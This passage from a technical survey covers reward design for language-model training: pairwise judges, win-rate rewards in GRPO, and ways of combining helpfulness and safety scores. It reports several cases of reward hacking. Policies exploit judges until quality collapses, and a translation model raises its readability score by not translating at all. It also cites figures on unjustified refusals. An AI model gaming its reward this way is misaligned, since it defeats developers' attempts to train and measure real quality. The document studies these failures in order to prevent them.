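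Reflection compared several of these options while training Beam with GRPO. A language model judge compared each response with the anchor on the nine attributes and chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. Reflection mapped these levels onto rewards from 0 to 1. This worked better than having the judge score each response alone, because those scores used only about a quarter of the reward range within a group. It also worked better than a reward based on preference logits, the numbers a language model converts into probabilities for its possible verdicts. The logits saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward to responses barely better than the anchor or no better at all.

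The failure of the logits is consistent with the earlier point that a near-certain preference can reflect a very small improvement. With a five-level verdict, the judge rates how much better the response is, so it can be certain and still answer "slightly". The narrow range of the separate scores probably did harm because random variation in the judge's scores was large compared with the real differences. The scale alone would not have mattered, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. Reflection gives no results for the rejected options, so the size of the improvement over them is unknown.

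A pilot experiment in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) points to a different choice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would take for its own. DeepSeek judged one answer at a time, and p was the probability it assigned to having written that answer. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (KodCode).

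| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Log-odds | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| p | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 if p > 50%, otherwise 0 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Each result comes from a single training run, and the choice of test questions alone gives the average a standard error of about 2 points. Rewarding log p probably does work better than rewarding the binary verdict, but the order of the other rewards is uncertain.

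The two experiments compared different things, so they do not contradict each other. Reflection did not report a test of log p, and the pilot had no graded verdict. The judges' probabilities probably also lay in different ranges. In the pilot, the judge gave the student's answers an average p of about 0.32 in mathematics and 0.35 in programming before training. Many groups of four would have had no answer with p above 0.5, and the binary verdict would have treated all the answers in such a group as equal. Beam's rewards saturated near the maximum, where log p also hardly changes. A graded verdict seems most useful when the judge is overconfident, and log p seems most useful when most responses still lose.

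### Win rates within a group

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, apply pairwise judgements to image generation. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of G images, and a pairwise model picks the better image in every pair. An image's reward is its win rate within the group:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

The method is meant to stop GRPO from amplifying trivial score differences between similar images, which Wang, Li and colleagues call an "illusory advantage". In their experiments, training on the scorer HPSv2 oversaturated the colors, and training on another scorer, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

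Using win rates as rewards preserved image quality much better. The overall score on the researchers' own benchmark, UniGenBench, rose by 5.84 percentage points, with gains of about 12 points on rendering text and on prompts that require logical reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the larger spread of win rates, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that spread too. If the pairwise model puts the images in a strict order, they get the same set of advantages as any other strictly ordered group of the same size, even when the images are all equally good. A larger spread therefore can't prevent small differences from counting too much.

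Win rates could also help because, like group ranks, they keep one extreme score from dominating a group. This is true even if they come from an ordinary scorer, but an image that the scorer ranks first because it is dark still gets the largest advantage. A pairwise model may also make fewer mistakes, because it can compare two similar images directly. If it is unsure and its choices among three images form a cycle, all three get a win rate of 0.5 and the policy does not change.

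### The cost of comparing responses

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Comparing each response with one anchor takes 16. The tournaments described earlier fall between these extremes. The general preference model also takes less compute than judging every pair, since it computes one embedding per response and then needs only simple arithmetic for each pair.

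*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise data to train a judge that scores one response at a time, so each response needs only one judgement during policy training. To train the judge, the method samples several critiques and scores for both the preferred and the rejected response. The reward for giving the preferred response a score s is the average of σ(s − s′) over the rejected response's scores s′. Song and colleagues report that these judges come close to leading pairwise judges on benchmarks and produce better policies with much less computation. However, they cannot represent cyclic preferences.

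Language models that compare two responses often favor one position, such as the first. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for this but doubles the computation. Reflection instead kept the policy's response in the same position in every comparison for a given prompt. If the first position adds the same amount to every reward in a group, subtracting the group's mean removes it. The correction is incomplete near the end of a graded scale. If the bias raises each rating by one level, responses that should be rated "slightly favored" and "strongly favored" both get the top level, and the difference between them is lost.

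### Judges that a policy can exploit

Later experiments with pairwise judges show that optimizing preferences directly doesn't avoid reward hacking, although Munos and colleagues suggest that it could. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked the better one, and direct preference optimization made that story more likely relative to the other. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its verdicts cancelled out.

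Following Gao and colleagues, the study used a larger "gold" model as the reference for true quality. This model, based on Qwen3-32B, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The smaller judges were trained on its judgments; some answered immediately, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold model.

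When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo and fell to 501 by step 460. A reasoning judge with no special training was 60% accurate, compared with 83% for the trained one, but its policy had 542 Elo at the same step. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories therefore did not predict how useful a judge would remain as the policy changed. The gold model answered without reasoning, which may have favored non-reasoning judges, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in their results.

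The problem was milder in the Turing-test experiment, where the student's wrong answers came to look more like the teacher's answers. On database queries, the judge's average probability for wrong answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49 over two passes through the training prompts, while its probability for correct answers stayed near 0.95.

Beam's first training recipe also peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. Reflection switched to stronger judges and anchors, subtracted a penalty for long answers, and added two graders that reduced the reward for habits such as unnecessary follow-up questions and unjustified refusals. It also collected new human judgements every two weeks, because annotators' priorities shifted from coverage towards focus as the model improved. With the final recipe, ratings rose throughout training. Reflection's automatic comparisons predicted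 a 56.5% win rate for Beam against GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

These penalties do not depend on pairwise judgements. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used similar penalties with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. During training, a language model looked for behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote new penalties for them. On a benchmark of mental health conversations, the final policy scored 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them.

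## Combining helpfulness and safety rewards

Many developers train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training requires a single reward, so they have to combine the two scores. The obvious method is a weighted sum, w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_safe, but a dangerous response can then still get a high reward if it is helpful enough. Other methods transform each score before adding them, multiply the scores, or use only one score at a time.

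### Why a weighted sum of raw scores fails

The arbitrary offset of each prompt does no harm when helpfulness and safety rewards are added, but their different scales cause problems. Score gaps reflect how consistently annotators agree, so if annotators nearly always agree about safety but often disagree about helpfulness, the safety scores will be more spread out and will dominate an equally weighted sum, regardless of which property matters more to the developer.

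Changing the weights can equalize the spreads of the helpfulness and safety scores, but a high score on one can still offset a low score on the other. Suppose a response leads its reference by 5 points on helpfulness and trails by 4 on safety. People would find it more helpful than the reference 99.3% of the time but safer only 1.8% of the time. With equal weights, it still gets a higher combined reward than a response that leads by 0.4 points on both. Even with 90% of the weight on safety, nine points of helpfulness make up for one point of safety. Reward hacking makes this worse, because an inflated helpfulness score can offset the penalty for a response that is actually dangerous.

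### The probability of being good on every property

Wang and colleagues extend their derivation of the log-sigmoid transform to several properties, so the reward becomes the log-probability that a response is good on all of them. If people's judgements of the properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is a product:

p(good on all) = Πᵢ σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ)

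The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ)

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The log-odds are 2.20 on each property for the first response, and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs add up to about 4.4, so training on raw scores favors neither. The probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and 0.4455, so the transformed sum favors the first response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and about 395 at β = 0.1.

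A sum of plain sigmoids would also favor the balanced response in this example, but it allows much worse trade-offs in other cases. The table compares the three sums for five responses. The first two columns give each response's chance of beating the reference.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Raw scores | Sigmoids | Log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 1.80 | −0.21 |
| 99% | 45% | 4.39 | 1.44 | −0.81 |
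| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 3.02 | 1.02 | −3.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | −2.30 | 1.00 | −9.21 |

The sum of sigmoids is the expected number of properties on which a response is good. It therefore rates a very helpful response that is almost certainly unsafe about the same as one that is mediocre on both properties. Lowering the chance of being safe from 2% to 0.01% reduces the sum of sigmoids by only 0.02, but reduces the sum of log-sigmoids by 5.3. If a response's chance of being helpful rises from 50% to 60%, its chance of being safe can fall from 10% to zero without reducing the sum of sigmoids, but only to 8.3% without reducing the sum of log-sigmoids.

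However, the log-sigmoids do not make safety a hard requirement. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal has a 95% chance of beating the reference on safety and a 1% chance on helpfulness, while a full answer has a 2% chance on safety and a 95% chance on helpfulness. The product is 0.0095 for the refusal and 0.019 for the full answer, so training favors the dangerous answer by a factor of 2 at β = 1 and about 1,000 at β = 0.1. The formula treats a useless response as just as bad as a dangerous one. A developer who considers danger worse has to choose a lower reference for helpfulness on such prompts or define helpfulness so that a good refusal counts as helpful.

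### Reference levels in place of weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights and adjust the references instead. Lowering the reference for either helpfulness or safety makes that reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

For example, suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 among the starting policy's responses. The safety reference is the median, and the helpfulness reference is the 75th percentile. The table shows the slope of each log-sigmoid at three stages of training.

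| Scores relative to the starting median | Helpfulness slope | Safety slope |
|---|---|---|
| both at the median | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| both 3 points above | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| helpfulness 3 points above, safety at the median | 0.089 | 0.50 |

When both scores are at the same level, the higher reference gives helpfulness 1.3 to 1.9 times as much influence as safety. When only helpfulness has improved, safety has more than five times as much influence as helpfulness. A fixed weight gives the same ratio in all three rows.

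The derivation suggests a way to interpret weights on the transformed scores, although Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation. A weight of 2 on the safety term squares the probability that the response is safe, as if the response had to pass two independent safety judgements and one helpfulness judgement.

### Tests with best-of-k and PPO

The experiments used the same small reward models and policy as the single-reward tests, and all PPO prompts came from the helpfulness data. For the baseline, Wang and colleagues tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best results. The best weight for best-of-k sampling (also called best-of-n) was 0.5, so they set both references at the starting policy's median. For PPO it was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They did not search for the best references, so the baseline had more tuning.

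A response won if the larger T5-XXL model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The sum of log-sigmoids had a higher win rate than the weighted sum in best-of-k, with k up to 191 (a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats), and in PPO at every level of KL divergence. Wang and colleagues credit the gain at low KL divergence to the "and" effect, since little reward hacking is possible when a policy is close to its starting point. At high KL divergence, the weighted sum's win rate declined and the gap became much larger. They attribute this larger gap mainly to reduced reward hacking with the sum of log-sigmoids.

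Best-of-k gives clearer evidence for the "and" effect than PPO does. With one reward model, a strictly increasing transform never changes which of k responses scores highest, so any gain with two reward models must come from how the transform combines their scores. In PPO, the transform had already helped at low KL divergence with a single reward, so the "and" effect may not explain the whole gain. The responses also support Wang and colleagues' explanation. At a KL divergence of about 14 nats, the two scores were often similar after training on the sum of transformed rewards, whereas training on the weighted sum often left one score much higher than the other.

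The measure suits the transform, because exceeding the median by a wide margin earns no extra credit, and in best-of-k the medians were also the reference levels. But a developer who wants both properties needs a measure of this kind, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for image generators, the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward at once. In its experiments, training a generator only to match its prompts raised the matching score by 7.3% but lowered a human-preference score by 4.4%. The paper's own method, which sets a separate target for each prompt, produced images that improved on two rewards at once 48% of the time and on four rewards 17% of the time, compared with 25% and 6% for independent coin flips.

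### Are the judgements independent?

The independence assumption is that, for a given response, knowing that someone found it helpful doesn't help predict whether that person found it safe. Helpfulness and safety can still be correlated across responses, and the two scores were negatively correlated in Wang and colleagues' starting policy. The assumption could easily be false. For example, a reader who trusts a medical answer may find it both helpful and safe, while one who distrusts it may find it neither.

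The comparisons used to fit the two reward models can't test this assumption, because each one records a judgment about only one property. But the assumption can have only a limited effect. If a response is good on two properties with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that it is good on both lies between p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂. In Wang and colleagues' example, this gives 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for the other. The balanced response is therefore 1.8 to 2.0 times as likely to be good on both, however the two properties depend on each other.

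The limits are wider for mediocre responses. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and the formula gives 25%.

Dependence does the most harm when a developer adds many overlapping properties. Suppose five measures of helpfulness always agree, and each gives a response a 60% chance of being good. The true chance of being good on all five is 60%, but multiplying the five probabilities gives 7.8%. Helpfulness then counts five times as much as a single safety measure with the same probability. The nine attributes that Reflection's annotators rated would cause this problem, since one quality factor dominated the ratings. Combining similar measures into one score before the transform would avoid it.

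### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's chat models from 2023 used one score at a time. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, developers tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. For each response, the reward was

- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise

Both scores were probabilities between 0 and 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other unsafe responses would receive the helpfulness score unless their prompt had a tag.

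The rule prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting a safety score below 0.15, but it makes the reward jump at that threshold. Suppose the prompt is untagged and the response has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, its reward drops from 0.9 to 0.14. If the helpfulness score is instead 0.05, the same fall in safety raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.14, so an unhelpful response can gain reward by becoming slightly less safe.

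Meta then converted the chosen score back into log-odds, undoing the sigmoid, and whitened the result to make training more stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty. Converting to log-odds widens the gaps between high scores, whereas bounded methods narrow them. Whitening preserves the relative sizes of these gaps, so improvements at the top of the scale are still fully rewarded. The KL coefficient β was small, at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

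*Llama 2* reports that its reward models did not diverge from a more general reward model used as a check. Meta trained the policy for only 200 to 400 PPO iterations, used held-out prompts for early stopping, and kept updating the reward models as the policy improved. These precautions may have done more to prevent divergence than the shape of the reward did.

*Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for helping reasoning models recover from unsafe lines of thought, also makes the reward depend on whether the prompt is harmful. Unsafe responses and refusals of benign prompts get a reward of 0, and all other responses get 1. Helpfulness therefore can't offset a lack of safety, but a bare refusal of a harmful request gets the same reward as one that offers a useful alternative.

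### Normalizing each reward separately in GRPO

With GRPO, developers often add the rewards and then normalize the total within each group to get the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the largest variance then has the most influence on the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

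Ichihara and colleagues trained language models to translate English, rewarding both accuracy and readability. The readability score varied more, and with ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise it by not translating at all. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. GPT-4o-mini judged the win rates against the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Method | Output not in Chinese | Win rate |
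|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the balance between the two rewards. Adding a large penalty for output in other languages reduced GRPO's share of such output to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Normalizing with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from earlier data, also worked almost as well as MO-GRPO on translation into Japanese. The important step was therefore to put the rewards on similar scales, which doesn't require normalizing them separately in each group.

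*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward within each group of responses, then normalizes the total across the batch. The researchers emphasize that GRPO loses distinctions between responses by adding the rewards before normalizing. Suppose one response in a group of two meets neither of two requirements. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 1 whether it meets one requirement or both. With separate normalization, its normalized rewards sum to 1 if it meets one requirement and 2 if it meets both.

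A group of four shows another lost distinction. Each response earns 1 for being safe and 1 for being helpful.

| Response | Safe | Helpful | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

Adding the two rewards before normalizing gives the unsafe response D the same score as the unhelpful responses B and C. Normalizing each reward separately penalizes D more, but only because unsafe responses are rarer in this group. If unhelpful responses were rarer, they would get the larger penalty. Separate normalization can also still lose distinctions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses get 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The two normalized rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues claim that their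 method produces non-zero advantages here.

In their experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another experiment rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct mathematical answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model solved 53.1% of the AIME competition problems after training with GDPO and 50.2% after training with GRPO. It had solved 55.4% before training, but most of its answers then exceeded the limit.

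Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers were too long. Short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model learned them first at either weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, the model trained with GDPO solved 57.7% of the AIME problems, and 12.3% of its answers were too long, up from 0.2%. For safety, the equivalent would be to reward helpfulness only in responses that pass a safety check.

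*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends this kind of gating because, in a sum, a response can earn the extra rewards even when its answer is wrong. But gating can leave a weak policy with too few rewards to learn from. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a sum, a product and GDPO on science questions, with rewards for format and correctness. The table gives each method's overall score, which is the average over two benchmarks of its scores for format, accuracy and getting both right.

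| Model | GRPO on the sum | GRPO on the product | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

GDPO clearly beat adding the rewards on only one of the three models. Multiplying the rewards did worst on the other two, perhaps because a response that meets just one requirement gets no reward.

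Liang and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards, plus one policy that learns to fail on any of them. The policies share one network. At each token, PRISM adds the outputs of the reward policies and subtracts the output of the failing policy, which lets developers change the balance between rewards after training. PRISM scored 62.7, 71.3 and 69.3 on the three models, but the 71.3 appears to be an arithmetic error, since its components average 65.9. Using 65.9, the gain was large on one model and modest on the others.

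Normalizing the rewards separately also undoes the flattening in a sum of log-sigmoids, as GRPO's division does with a single reward. The table shows a group of four very safe responses, where the most helpful one is very slightly less safe than the others.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage, log-sigmoids added first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.0% | 1.24 | −0.10 |
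| 50% | 99.2% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 99.4% | −0.33 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 99.6% | −1.44 | −0.10 |

Separate normalization lets differences of less than one percentage point in safety cancel a large difference in helpfulness. A low variance can mean that a reward is measured on a small scale, which the developer should correct. It can also mean that the responses are already good enough on that property, and then the reward's small influence is intended. A developer who uses log-sigmoids should therefore add them before normalizing. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may not suit properties of unequal importance, such as safety and style.

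### How recent models mix safety and helpfulness

OpenAI multiplied the two rewards when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1, with the reward

r = h · s

When the reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, a response with a serious violation (s = 0) gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Because log(h · s) = log h + log s, the product ranks responses in the same order as the sum of the logarithms. But the gaps between rewards differ, especially among very unsafe responses, where the product varies little and the sum of the logarithms varies widely.

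The definition of h addresses the problem with refusals by letting a response score highly either for doing what the user asked or for explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. If a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and one with useful alternatives has h = 0.6, both with s = 1, the second gets six times the reward, while a dangerous answer gets zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training that rewarded correct refusals, using two otherwise matched models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Human reviewers judged responses to about 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for the new model. But the new method also changed the demonstrations used before reinforcement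 learning, and the researchers did not compare multiplying the rewards with adding them, so the results don't show how much the multiplication contributed.

Reflection instead mixed safety prompts into the training data for Beam's safety teacher, at a fixed share of 5%, and gave them their own judge, whose scores depended in part on whether the request was harmful. With GRPO's normalization, the share of safety prompts acts much like a reward weight. During this stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the starting model, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next training stage reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance.

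None of these methods protects a behavior that isn't rewarded. Raj and colleagues rewarded their Indian-language model for mathematics, science, following instructions and other tasks with checkable answers, but not for answering in the user's language. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In an unreleased version, they added a reward for using the requested language, and the model went back to using it.
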